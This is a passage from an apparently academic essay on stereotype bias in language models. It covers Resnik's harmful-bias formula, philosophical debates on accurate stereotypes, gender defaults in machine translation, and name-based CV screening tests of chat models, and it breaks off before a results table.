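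"Nurses are usually women" and "women are usually nurses" are different claims, and only the first is true. A word embedding doesn't distinguish them, because the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "she" is the same in either order. Software that used this similarity to guess women's jobs would treat a fact about nurses as a fact about women. A language model can learn separate probabilities for the two directions, so it doesn't have to make this mistake.

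### Resnik's formula for harmful bias

Resnik's general measure of bias, which implies no blame, asks how little a system's output depends on its input. For harmful bias he suggests a second formula:

Bₕ = 1 / D( P_f(o | r_f(a); X) ‖ P_f(o | r_n(a); X) )

| Symbol | Meaning | In CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| Bₕ | Harmful bias | The score for this system and this CV |
| f | The system | The screening software |
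| a | The input | The CV |
| o | An output | "Interview" or "reject" |
| X | The system's internal structure and parameters | The trained model |
| r_f(a) | The input as the system represents it | Everything it takes from the CV |
| r_n(a) | The same, without information it would be wrong to use | The CV without signs of gender or race |
| P_f | The probability the system gives to an output | The chance of an interview |
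| D | Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap between two sets of probabilities | How much the forbidden information changed the result |

Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of an interview when the software can't use her name. The table below shows what happens as her name makes more difference:

| Chance with the name | Chance without it | D | 1/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | Infinite |
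| 60% | 40% | 0.08 | 12.3 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.55 | 1.8 |

The printed formula ranks the software in the wrong order. It assigns infinite harmful bias to the software that ignores the name and the lowest score to the software that relies on it most. Resnik describes harmful bias in words as the extent to which a result comes from unacceptable uses of information, and D alone measures that. The inversion makes sense in his general formula, where bias means ignoring the input, but it should be removed here.

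Even the corrected formula measures improper use of information, not harm. D would be 0.08 whether the name raised the applicant's chances from 40% to 60% or lowered them from 60% to 40%. It would also be 0.08 if the output were a party guest's private guess that affected nobody's job.

The hardest part is r_n(a), since somebody has to decide what the system may not use. Deleting a name leaves the women's football team and the career break, which carry some of the same information. Resnik doesn't claim that his formula settles such questions. He borrows Blodgett and colleagues' point that they are value judgments, and says that his argument doesn't depend on any particular answer. (He also argues that nobody can fully remove harmful bias from language models as they now exist.)

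### Whether accuracy is an excuse

The strongest defence of acting on a stereotype starts with accurate stereotypes. The argument is that people may use an accurate statistic about a group because it is relevant evidence about the group's members, and people should use relevant evidence. Frederick Schauer developed a sophisticated version of this argument in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He pointed out that supposedly individual tests are also generalisations. An employer who relies on an exam mark assumes that the applicant will perform as others with similar marks have.

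Schauer's point shows that statistics about groups give some information about individuals. A doctor who ignored a patient's sex when assessing a breast lump, for example, would be a bad doctor.

Benjamin Eidelson offers a more careful reply in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). On his account, treating people as individuals allows generalising about them, but requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, where that evidence is relevant and available, and not disparaging their ability to choose for themselves. A CV is largely a record of such choices. A recruiter who has read ten years of someone's work history and still lets her gender lower his estimate of her commitment fails Eidelson's test, even if women in general leave the job sooner.

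This works less well where no individual evidence exists. If a sentence says only that someone is a nurse, a system that guesses "she" hasn't overlooked anything about that person. Erin Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), argues that no version of the idea can explain every case of wrongful stereotyping. A health service that invites all women over 50 for breast screening doesn't consider them individually either, and few people would say it wrongs them.

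Deborah Hellman looks instead at what an action expresses. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans them, which depends on history and social standing as well as on the act. A head teacher may seat pupils by surname, but seating Black pupils on one side and White pupils on the other is wrong even if the seats are equally good. Whether the distinction is accurate hardly matters. The party guest's assumption about a woman in a dress can likewise be insulting, while a guess about someone in blue scrubs is not, because women have a long history of being taken for the assistant.

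The weakness of this account is that people disagree about what an action expresses, and they disagree more when software performs it. Nobody intends the pronoun a model produces. Hellman's theory doesn't require intent, so it can still apply, but someone has to explain what a ranking expresses when no person ever reads it.

Her later argument about compounding injustice avoids that difficulty. In a 2018 essay on indirect discrimination, she proposes that people have a duty not to make an earlier injustice worse by using its results as a reason for further disadvantage. If building firms refused for decades to train women, then women applying for plumbing jobs may indeed have less experience. An employer who uses gender as a shortcut for experience further disadvantages today's female applicants because of that refusal, including those who did get the training. This is probably the most useful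 answer to the claim that a model only reflects the past, because it explains why acting on an accurate reflection can still be wrong. The duty doesn't forbid employers to ask for experience, however, and they often have good reason to.

Errors also fall unevenly. A system that always calls a nurse "she" makes all its mistakes on men. If 10% of nurses are men, its overall error rate is 10%, but those men meet the same mistake every time, in every product built this way.

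### Whether a belief can wrong someone

All these arguments concern actions, but some philosophers hold that merely believing a stereotype about someone can wrong them. They often cite the historian John Hope Franklin, who gave a dinner at his Washington club in 1995, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A White woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building may well have been staff, so her assumption had some statistical support.

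Rima Basu discusses a similar case in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), in which someone assumes from statistics that a Black diner will tip badly. She argues that the belief wrongs the diner even if the evidence supports it and it turns out to be true, because we owe each other care in what we believe as well as in what we do.

In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss connects the moral fault to a fault in reasoning. She proposes that people forming an opinion about someone often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. On her view, if they ignore that possibility, their conclusion isn't knowledge, however likely it is to be true. The woman at the club failed to consider that the man in front of her might be a guest, and better statistics would not have fixed that mistake.

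Critics doubt that morality should set standards for belief. Georgi Gardiner argued in 2018 that the bad beliefs in these examples go beyond the evidence, so they already fail ordinary standards of evidence. Statistics about the staff supported nothing firmer than "he probably works here." Endre Begby, by contrast, has argued that a person surrounded by misleading evidence can hold a prejudice rationally. If he is right, the believer may have reasoned as well as anyone could, and the fault must lie in something other than the reasoning.

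Gardiner's diagnosis fits language models fairly well. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 after "The nurse said that" accurately reflects its data. The overstatement occurs when a product prints "she" and omits the other 10%. Basu's argument is harder to apply to models because it concerns what believers owe to other people, and whether models have beliefs is disputed. It applies easily to a recruiter who adopts an assumption from a model's summary of an applicant.

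### What people judge harmful

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) suggests that members of the public don't accept accuracy as an excuse either. In the study, 23 language models wrote more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as "a person with a low income". The models made up the rest. Three models, two of them among the 23, then read the stories and recorded details about the character under 19 headings, such as age, religion and job.

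The researchers looked for traits that turned up together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Suppose 2% of all characters were Jewish, and 10% of those in business, finance or law were. The lift would be 5. The actual lift for that pair was 8.8. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Combining the ten languages gave 784 associations, and analysing each language separately brought the total to 1,580.

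A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated each association from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, and said whether they thought it was common in real life. About eight people rated each one. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more, and 118 of the 784 (15%) met that threshold.

| Given | The character was unusually often | Average harm rating | Thought common in real life? | Models, of 23 |
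|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in agriculture | Illiterate | 4.6 | Yes | 5 |
| Low income | Poorly educated | 3.9 | Yes | 23 |
| Non-binary | In the arts | 3.9 | Yes | 23 |
| Woman | In administrative support | 3.9 | Yes | 3 |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 3.7 | No | 12 |
| Child | Homeless | 1.6 | No | 5 |
| Child | A student | 1.1 | Yes | 23 |

Of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings, the panel thought that 26 were common in real life and 18 were not, and gave no clear answer on the other six. Many people evidently believe that a pattern can be both real and harmful to repeat. In their summary of the study, Le Jeune and colleagues give the example of poverty and education. The two are linked, but repeated stories about poor people with little schooling can still add to the stigma of being poor.

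The panel's instructions somewhat encouraged it to answer this way. Panelists were told that a pattern common in real life can still reinforce a harmful stereotype, with the link between basic education and conservative politics given as a possible example. Their answers about real life are also opinions, which nobody checked against a census.

The label "harmful" also hides much disagreement. The link between low income and insecure work counts as harmful with an average rating of only 3.0. Seven ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would give that average, even though three of the raters disagreed that the link was harmful. Almost 90% of the panel was White, and people in the stereotyped groups might have judged harm differently.

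Even so, the study detects a pattern that single examples can't show. One story about a Jewish banker harms nobody. The complaint is that across thousands of stories, bankers are Jewish far more often than other characters are, and no reader sees enough of the stories to notice. Tests that examine one answer at a time can't detect the pattern either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ's single questions, yet it was among the models that linked finance with Jewish characters. Every model tested produced at least 20 harmful associations.

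An association that names one group can reflect a stereotype about another. Twelve models linked Christians with little education. In the English stories, 46% of the Christian characters came from South or Central America, 47.5% were immigrants and 78% were poor. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that "Christian" was standing in for Latin American working-class immigrants, who were stereotyped in similar ways elsewhere in the stories.

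The models also rated the associations. Their average ratings correlated moderately with the panel's (0.62), but they underrated harm related to age, religion, income, education and immigration, and overrated harm related to gender. All of the models wrote stories containing associations they had rated as harmful.

None of this measures harm in Feinberg's sense. The panel saw one-line descriptions of the patterns, not the stories, and nobody tested whether reading the stories changed what people thought of farmers or Jews. The study is good evidence about which stereotypes models produce and which ones British adults object to. It does not show how much of the pattern came from web text, although the researchers suspect that shared training data explains why so many models produce similar stereotypes.

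### Before anyone uses the model

The published version of the WEAT study treats prejudice as acting on a stereotype, which suggests that word vectors stored on a server harm nobody. "No harm before deployment" is appealing as a general rule because it lets researchers study stereotypes freely and holds people responsible for what they do with them.

A historian might train word vectors on job advertisements from the 1950s and find "secretary" close to "girl". She has in a sense used the stereotype, but only to describe the advertisements, which neither helps nor harms anyone applying for a job today.

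Now suppose a company scores applicants with the same vectors, and the association takes one point off a man's application for a secretarial job. If the company interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, the lost point won't affect most men. A man who would have scored 85 still gets an interview with 84, but one who would have scored 70 gets 69 and is rejected. The average effect is tiny, but all of the harm falls on the few men for whom that point decides the interview.

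The vectors are identical in both cases, so the rule is right that harm depends on use. But "deployment" is a poor name for the difference, since the historian deployed her vectors too. The cases differ in whether anyone draws a conclusion about a particular person or presents the stereotype to readers as a description of the group.

It is harder to judge whether a laboratory does harm by publishing embeddings for others to build on. GloVe's makers did not themselves use it to reject applicants. But Blodgett and colleagues note that developers often feed embeddings into other systems, and whoever releases one can expect that. Publication seems best described as creating a risk. People can be responsible for a risk before anything goes wrong, as a miller who sells contaminated flour is responsible before anyone bakes with it. The risk from embeddings is harder to measure, though, because WEAT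 scores have proved a poor guide to how biased the finished application will be, whereas a chemist can test how poisonous flour is.

When reviewers asked Resnik for proof that biased language models do any harm, he reports, he was surprised by how hard it was to find systematic studies of real-world harm. Nearly everything he found, including Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect, showed bias under laboratory conditions and warned of what it could lead to. He replies that drug companies often delay or abandon a medicine on that kind of evidence, and that an American supermarket won't sell even a toaster oven without a safety label.

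That is a fair argument for caution, but it isn't evidence that the harm has happened. It also leaves open how much caution a given stereotype calls for, since delaying a useful medicine harms people too. Reviewers also objected that people are biased. Resnik answers that society has long experience of human prejudice and some idea of how to guard against it, but people have little practice in recognising a model's bias. He adds that a model's bias follows from its design, which can change.

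The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, includes the 2016 WEAT paper, which injured nobody. The paper is listed as *Report 1085*, one of ten reports under Incident 59, "Gender Biases in Google Translate", rather than as a separate incident. Incident 59 concerns a product that a great many people were already using, so the paper's inclusion doesn't show that research on stereotypes can count as a harmful event, or that harm occurs before deployment.

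The classifications of Incident 59 record its harm differently. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists no tangible harm but has a "yes" for "special interest intangible harm", a category that includes bias. An older version of the scheme, also on the AI Incident Database, lists "Harm caused" and no lives lost. The database's summary line alleges that Google's system harmed women. All three are consistent if the harm was representational.

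But the people who classified the incident disagreed about what had happened. One wrote that the study had found gender and age biases in Google Translate, although its age result came from word vectors. Another described biases of race, gender, age and sentiment in how AI systems understand words, which isn't about translation. The official date is 13 April 2017, the week *Science* published the study, but one annotator put the year as 2016. The entries don't include the name of anyone who received a wrong translation or any account of how it affected them.

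## Gender in online translation

The Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse don't give either person's gender, so anyone translating them into English usually has to add it. A human translator can read the rest of the document or ask the client, but software that receives only these six words can't.

Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian, Persian and Basque cause the same difficulty. Translation out of English causes a similar one, because languages such as French, Spanish, Italian, German and Greek mark gender on nouns. "The professor" becomes *el profesor* or *la profesora* in Spanish, even when the professor's gender is unclear from the English text.

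A system can guess a person's gender, show more than one version or avoid it altogether. English writers can avoid gender with "they", but in other languages the whole phrase may have to change. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) gives examples for Italian, where "pensioners" would normally be the masculine *i pensionati*. A translator could instead write *le persone in pensione* ("retired people") or *chi percepisce una pensione* ("those receiving a pension").

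In 2016, Google Translate used "he" or "she" even when the source text didn't specify gender. For the draft of the WEAT study, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues checked which pronoun it used for each of the 50 occupation words in their employment comparison. It used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter. The gender association of each word's vector "almost perfectly" predicted the pronoun, although the draft gives no figure for the match.

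The vectors placed jobs on a continuous scale from strongly male to strongly female, but the translation could use only "he" or "she". A job that leaned slightly male could get the same "he" as one done almost entirely by men.

### The most accurate guess

Suppose 60 of 100 doctors are men, and a system has to translate one sentence about each doctor with no clue to the doctor's gender.

| Method | Correct | Men called "she" | Women called "he" | Share of "he" in the output |
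|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "he" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Write "he" at random, 60% of the time | 52 on average | 24 | 24 | 60% |
| Show both versions | No guess | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The 52 comes from adding the chance of correctly guessing a man to the chance of correctly guessing a woman: (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52. More generally, if the system writes "he" with probability q, its accuracy is

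0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

When most doctors are men, a system that has to guess a doctor's gender becomes steadily more accurate the more often it writes "he", so it is most accurate when it always does. This is true however small the majority. If 51 of 100 doctors were men, always writing "he" would be right 51 times, while writing "he" for a random 51% of them would be right about 50 times. The system would gain about one correct answer, but its output would never refer to a doctor as a woman.

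Even a system that has learned the proportions perfectly will therefore not reproduce them if it always makes the most accurate single guess. This is a problem for the reflection view, whose supporters tend to treat accuracy and faithful reflection as the same thing. A developer whose system gives only one pronoun per sentence has to choose between them.

Random guessing still gets the gender wrong for 60% of the women and only 40% of the men, and it could change a doctor's gender between paragraphs. Showing both versions avoids these problems, but leaves the choice to a reader who may not know Turkish or the doctor's gender.

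### Ten years of "We can fix that!"

The historian of science Londa Schiebinger wrote in 2014 that translation software defaulted to masculine pronouns because "he" was more common on the web. She had invited Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard, where they listened for about 20 minutes and said, "We can fix that!" Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) open *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, a review of 133 papers, with her story and conclude that no simple technical fix exists.

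In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates and colleagues ran an early large test of Google Translate, using twelve genderless languages and a long list of jobs. The system used "he" more often than the share of men in those jobs would suggest, especially for jobs in science and engineering.

In December 2018, Google acknowledged that its translations tended to make doctors male and nurses female, and it began showing both feminine and masculine versions of some translations (Google, 2018). The change covered phrases and sentences from Turkish into English, and single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

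A different kind of test came from Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. Their test set, WinoMT, uses English sentences that do contain a clue, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The doctor is presumably a woman, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora*. Four commercial systems and two academic ones all made stereotyped errors in all eight target languages. These are mistakes in a way that "He is a doctor" may not be, because the source text contained the answer. (Savoldi and colleagues point out that sentences of this type can have more than one reading. "Her" could be the nurse, or someone else in the room.)

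Paired translations solved only part of the problem. On 20 February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues entered the Finnish version of the doctor and nurse sentences into Google Translate and DeepL, and both returned "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse. Three months later, Murat, Desforges and Duhamel, in *From data to discrimination*, reported the same result in Google Translate for the original Turkish sentences, joined with *ve* ("and").

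Offering paired feminine and masculine translations becomes harder when a sentence mentions several people of unknown gender. A sentence with one such person needs two versions, one with two people needs four, and one with n people needs 2ⁿ. Savoldi and colleagues cite work in which realistic sentences produced more than ten alternatives. None of these versions includes people who are neither men nor women.

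Google's help page says gender-specific translations don't yet work with all the options in its translation service, and refers users to a list of supported languages and text lengths. In February 2026 the company added alternative translations written with its Gemini models, along with advice on when to use each. Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, recommends these alternatives especially for idioms and colloquial phrases. A similar interface could also explain why a translation uses a particular pronoun.

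### What current systems choose

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, tested six systems on 9,805 English texts about 436 kinds of job. None of the texts gave the worker's gender. The researchers measured how often each system used a masculine or feminine form in French and Greek, and compared the result with a reference share:

GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

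If half of a job's workers are men and a system uses the masculine 96% of the time, the score is (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.92. This was Google Translate's overall score for French with an equal split as the reference.

They also grouped jobs by how people had rated them in a 1975 study of occupational stereotypes. Converting their scores back into percentages gives the share of masculine translations:

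| System and target language | Jobs seen as men's | Jobs seen as neutral | Jobs seen as women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, French | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Google Translate, Greek | 99.5% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5, French | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5, Greek | 98.5% | 97.5% | 48% |
| NLLB (1.3 billion parameters), French | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |
| NLLB (1.3 billion parameters), Greek | 87.5% | 86% | 57% |

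The systems were almost as likely to use a masculine form for a job that people saw as neutral as for one they saw as a man's. They also rarely varied the gender they used for a given job. On average, they used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 jobs, and in every text for 293 of them. This is close to what the calculation for doctors predicts for a system that always picks the more likely form.

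Accuracy can't fully explain the genders these systems choose. More than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women in 2023, yet most of the systems made secretaries masculine in over 80% of French translations. For a secretary picked at random, such a system would be right at most 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26), while one that always used the feminine would be right more than 90% of the time.

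Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that the translations matched stereotypes slightly better than employment figures. Farkas and Németh reached a similar conclusion for Hungarian and English in an earlier study of Google Translate, *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020). They found bias against both genders, though much more often against women.

This supports the argument that systems learn people's conceptions of jobs. There is less evidence that those conceptions are old. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues write that the output often resembles the labour market of decades ago, but their employment data begin in 2011, so they had no figures from that period to compare it with. They also had Claude 3.5 write their test texts, because when they searched 250,000 texts from C4 and a translation dataset for suitable examples, they found enough variety for only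 43 kinds of job.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, used more recent systems and a little-studied language. They translated 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French, then compared the gender given to each occupation with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service. A correlation of 1 would mean the share of feminine translations rose exactly in line with the share of women in the job.

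| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

These correlations are far below the 0.90 between word vectors and US jobs. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but one would expect a drop when software turns a graded association into one of two forms. All the systems favoured the masculine. The clearest case was "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5% of Basque workers are women, but for which the systems on average used the masculine form at about 25 times the share of men in the job. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

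Murillo and colleagues also translated in the other direction, into Basque, to see whether the systems handled sentences about women worse. The differences were mostly small and not statistically significant, and a few systems translating from English did slightly better on sentences about women. The bias was therefore much stronger in the choice of gendered forms than in general translation quality.

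In translations into English, the choice of "he" or "she" plainly indicates the person's gender. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation from six genderless languages, including Turkish, Persian and Indonesian. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

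The overall accuracy scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 89% when the context showed which pronoun to use but only 36% across the whole test. When the context did not show this, the reference answer used "one". After a sentence about a king and a queen, for example, the expected translation was "One is helpful and kind." Few English speakers would write that, so a low score partly reflects the unusual answer the test required.

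### Defaults and clues

A translation system can get better at using clues about gender without changing its default when there are none. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) measured both in several families of open models. TowerPlus, a model with extra training for translation, was the best at changing the gender when the context called for it, but it also had the strongest masculine default, between 89.1% and 92.8% depending on the target language.

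A user who writes "the engineer finished her shift" should get the correct gender more often from TowerPlus than from older models, but one who writes only "the engineer" will probably still get a masculine translation. Even when the sentence indicated gender, the models without translation training made more errors with women in male-dominated jobs than with women in female-dominated jobs.

### When the masculine is only grammar

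*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses Icelandic to raise a good objection to tests for gender bias in translation. Of 394 Icelandic occupation terms in one earlier study, 381 were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter. Speakers generally use the masculine noun for a woman too, and masculine adjectives and pronouns that agree with it are grammatically correct. A system would lose points for writing normal Icelandic if a test counted every masculine form as bias.

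French and Spanish speakers also use masculine forms when they don't know someone's gender, as Murillo and colleagues acknowledge. Some French readers will take the masculine as a convention and assume nothing about the worker's gender, so a French translation that is masculine 96% of the time is not equivalent to an English one that uses "he" 96% of the time.

Translation systems tend to use feminine forms for jobs that people associate with women, such as nurse and midwife. A grammatical convention of using the masculine for an unknown person can't explain this, because it would apply to those jobs too. The convention probably accounts for much of the high overall rate of masculine forms, and stereotypes probably explain which jobs get feminine forms instead.

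### Translation through English

Some errors occur even when the original sentence makes a person's gender clear. The French sentence *une historienne écrit un livre* means that a female historian is writing a book. In *Automated translation is hopelessly sexist, but don’t blame the algorithm*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril reports that Google Translate consistently translated *historienne* as a male historian in other languages with gendered nouns.

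The reason was that Google translated between such languages in two steps, with English in the middle:

1. *Une historienne* became "a historian", which can refer to a man or a woman.
2. The system then had to guess the gender of "a historian" in the target language, and it chose the masculine.

Because of its design, Google's system discarded the historian's gender, and the second step then filled the gap with a stereotype learned from training data. Bing Translator and eTranslation, the European Commission's service, kept the historian female. Google's system cannot be defended here as only reflecting the text, since the user had specified that the historian was a woman.

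Online translation systems can misgender men in the same way. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues tested an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting, as a boy, to be a sexy dancer in music videos. Google Translate and DeepL both used the feminine word for "dancer" in German, although the Italian noun was masculine. ChatGPT and Gemini got the gender right. Translating through English would explain the error, because "a sexy dancer" doesn't specify gender, but the researchers didn't test for this.

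Training data can also improve a translation without anyone planning it. eTranslation's setting for intellectual-property case law used "he/she" when translating the Finnish for "he or she takes care of children", while other services usually chose "she". Markus Foti, who heads the eTranslation team, told Kayser-Bril that his staff had not decided on this. The system had learned "he/she" from human translations of court rulings. This example supports Foti's view that training data is the main cause of sexist translations, though the historian example is equally strong evidence against it.

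Kayser-Bril also searched ParaCrawl, a public collection of translated web text that eTranslation and others use for training. In its French–English part, "man" and "woman" were almost equally common, appearing in about 1 million and 900,000 phrases respectively. But male ministers and members of parliament appeared five times as often as female ones, even though half of France's ministers and two-fifths of its members of parliament were women. Balancing the number of men and women in a dataset would not have corrected this difference in the jobs they were shown holding.

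### The cost of a feminine translation

Most studies of translation bias count words in a system's output. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much work the output creates for people. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences that mention a person, then asked 88 participants to correct the results. For each translation, one participant had to make it refer to a woman and another had to make it refer to a man. The participants didn't know the purpose of the study.

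These are the totals for professional translators, with 250 sentences for each gender:

| Translation from English | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, gender unclear | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unclear | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
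| German, gender unclear | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |

Across all the experiments, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed more than three times as much editing. The gap in time was even wider for Italian high-school students than for professionals. The students spent 2 hours 8 minutes on the feminine versions and 29 minutes on the masculine ones. They mostly corrected the gender and left the rest of the sentence alone, so their times may better isolate the extra time the masculine default adds.

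This is better evidence of harm than an association score because someone spends the extra time. A woman who translates her own biography or CV gets worse service than a man who translates his, in addition to any representational harm. The size of the gap depends on the text. Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, which is realistic for a biography but not for a washing-machine manual.

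Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the price of having a professional correct the Italian translations. Under one common scheme, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine €177.30, a difference of 14%. The scheme has a lower rate for texts that need fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.92, so slightly fewer corrections would have made the prices equal. Under another scheme, which charges by the length of the original, the customer pays the same for both, and the translator isn't paid for the additional work.

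The usual automatic scores were a poor guide to the gap in editing between feminine and masculine translations. The gap between a sentence's feminine and masculine scores had a correlation of only −0.19 with the gap in editing, so a developer could improve a benchmark result without saving users much time.

### When translations return to the web

People publish machine translations, and web crawlers collect them. *ConGA* (2026) found that language models tend to use masculine forms in Italian for people whose gender is unspecified. It warns that later systems may learn from such output in training and strengthen the imbalance.

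The web contains enough translated text for this to matter. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) analysed 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from Common Crawl archives dated December 2017 to February 2020. Every sentence had a translation in at least one other language, and 57.1% appeared in three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests that machines had produced many of them.

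The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of the unique English sentences in the archives had a translation, compared with 17.5% of the French ones. In less widely used languages, machine translations probably make up a large part of all online text. Much of this text seems to start as low-quality English articles that website owners translate in bulk for advertising revenue.

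That direction affects which stereotypes could return. An English article about a doctor can't carry "he" into Turkish or Finnish, which have no gendered pronouns. Translation would do more damage in a language with gendered nouns and little other text online. Suppose such a language has 1,000 web sentences about pharmacists, 550 feminine and 450 masculine, and a translation system that defaults to the masculine adds 250 masculine ones. The masculine share rises from 45% to 700/1,250, or 56%, and a later system that picks the more common form would switch from feminine to masculine.

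Nobody has shown that this has happened. Thompson and colleagues measured the quality and subject matter of the translations but not their gender, and *ConGA* presents the loop only as a risk. Developers can also filter out some machine-translated text before training. Thompson and colleagues suggest looking for sentences that appear in many languages, since these are the most likely to be machine-translated.

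## Names and stereotypes in CV review

A wrong pronoun in a translation does mostly representational harm, but hiring software can do allocative harm. Researchers test for this by sending out applications that are identical except for the name and comparing the responses. Economists ran these paired-CV tests on employers long before anyone ran them on language models, so the models' results can be compared with those of human employers.

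### How employers respond to names

The best-known experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, each randomly given a distinctively White or distinctively Black name. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with White names and 6.5% of those with Black names, so the callback rate was 50% higher for White names.

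Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large US Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The reply rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white names than for Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite the study's smaller figure of 1.6 points, which compares applicants within the same employer and type of job. The gap varied considerably between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

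An employer who rejects an applicant named Lakisha may be reacting to assumptions about her parents' income or schooling as well as her race. This makes the employer's reasons harder to identify, but she is denied an interview in either case.

### The same names in word vectors

The second set of names in WEAT came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment, and the effect sizes for these names were 1.50 and 1.28. The names that reduced applicants' callbacks in Boston and Chicago were therefore also more strongly associated with unpleasant words in web text.

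The WEAT result doesn't show that software built on those vectors would reject anyone. The test involves no vacancy, qualifications or pass mark. A program that ranks CVs by their similarity to a job advertisement compares them with words like "payroll" and "forklift", and doesn't need to measure how close they are to "wonderful".

The name is also a small part of a CV. Suppose a program scores a 200-word CV by averaging each word's similarity to the advertisement, and changing the name lowers the similarity of two words from 0.30 to 0.10. The score falls by (2 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.002. That matters only to applicants within 0.002 of the cut-off, but quite a few may be that close if 5,000 people apply for one job.

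An older case shows how a learned pattern can affect how applicants are ranked. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The pattern was in the company's own records, so the tool could learn it without names or web text.

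Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. Each case is a statistical comparison, so these percentages measure how consistent the preference was, not how many applicants would have lost an interview.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

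Gao and colleagues asked chat models to make the decision directly. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their first and last names differed, and these came from the lists used in the two experiments on employers.

Each prompt began with an instruction to act as a hiring manager, followed by the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, and then one candidate's profile. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering that candidate a phone interview. The two candidates appeared in separate prompts, so the model couldn't compare them and detect that only the name differed.

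OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the same answer to both candidates in most pairs. Those pairs cancel out. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired answers, measures how far they departed from that:

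(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Anything above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level.

For gender, the researchers formed 48,048 pairs of men and women in the same way. In the table, a positive gap favours White or male names, and "n.s." marks a gap that could easily be zero.

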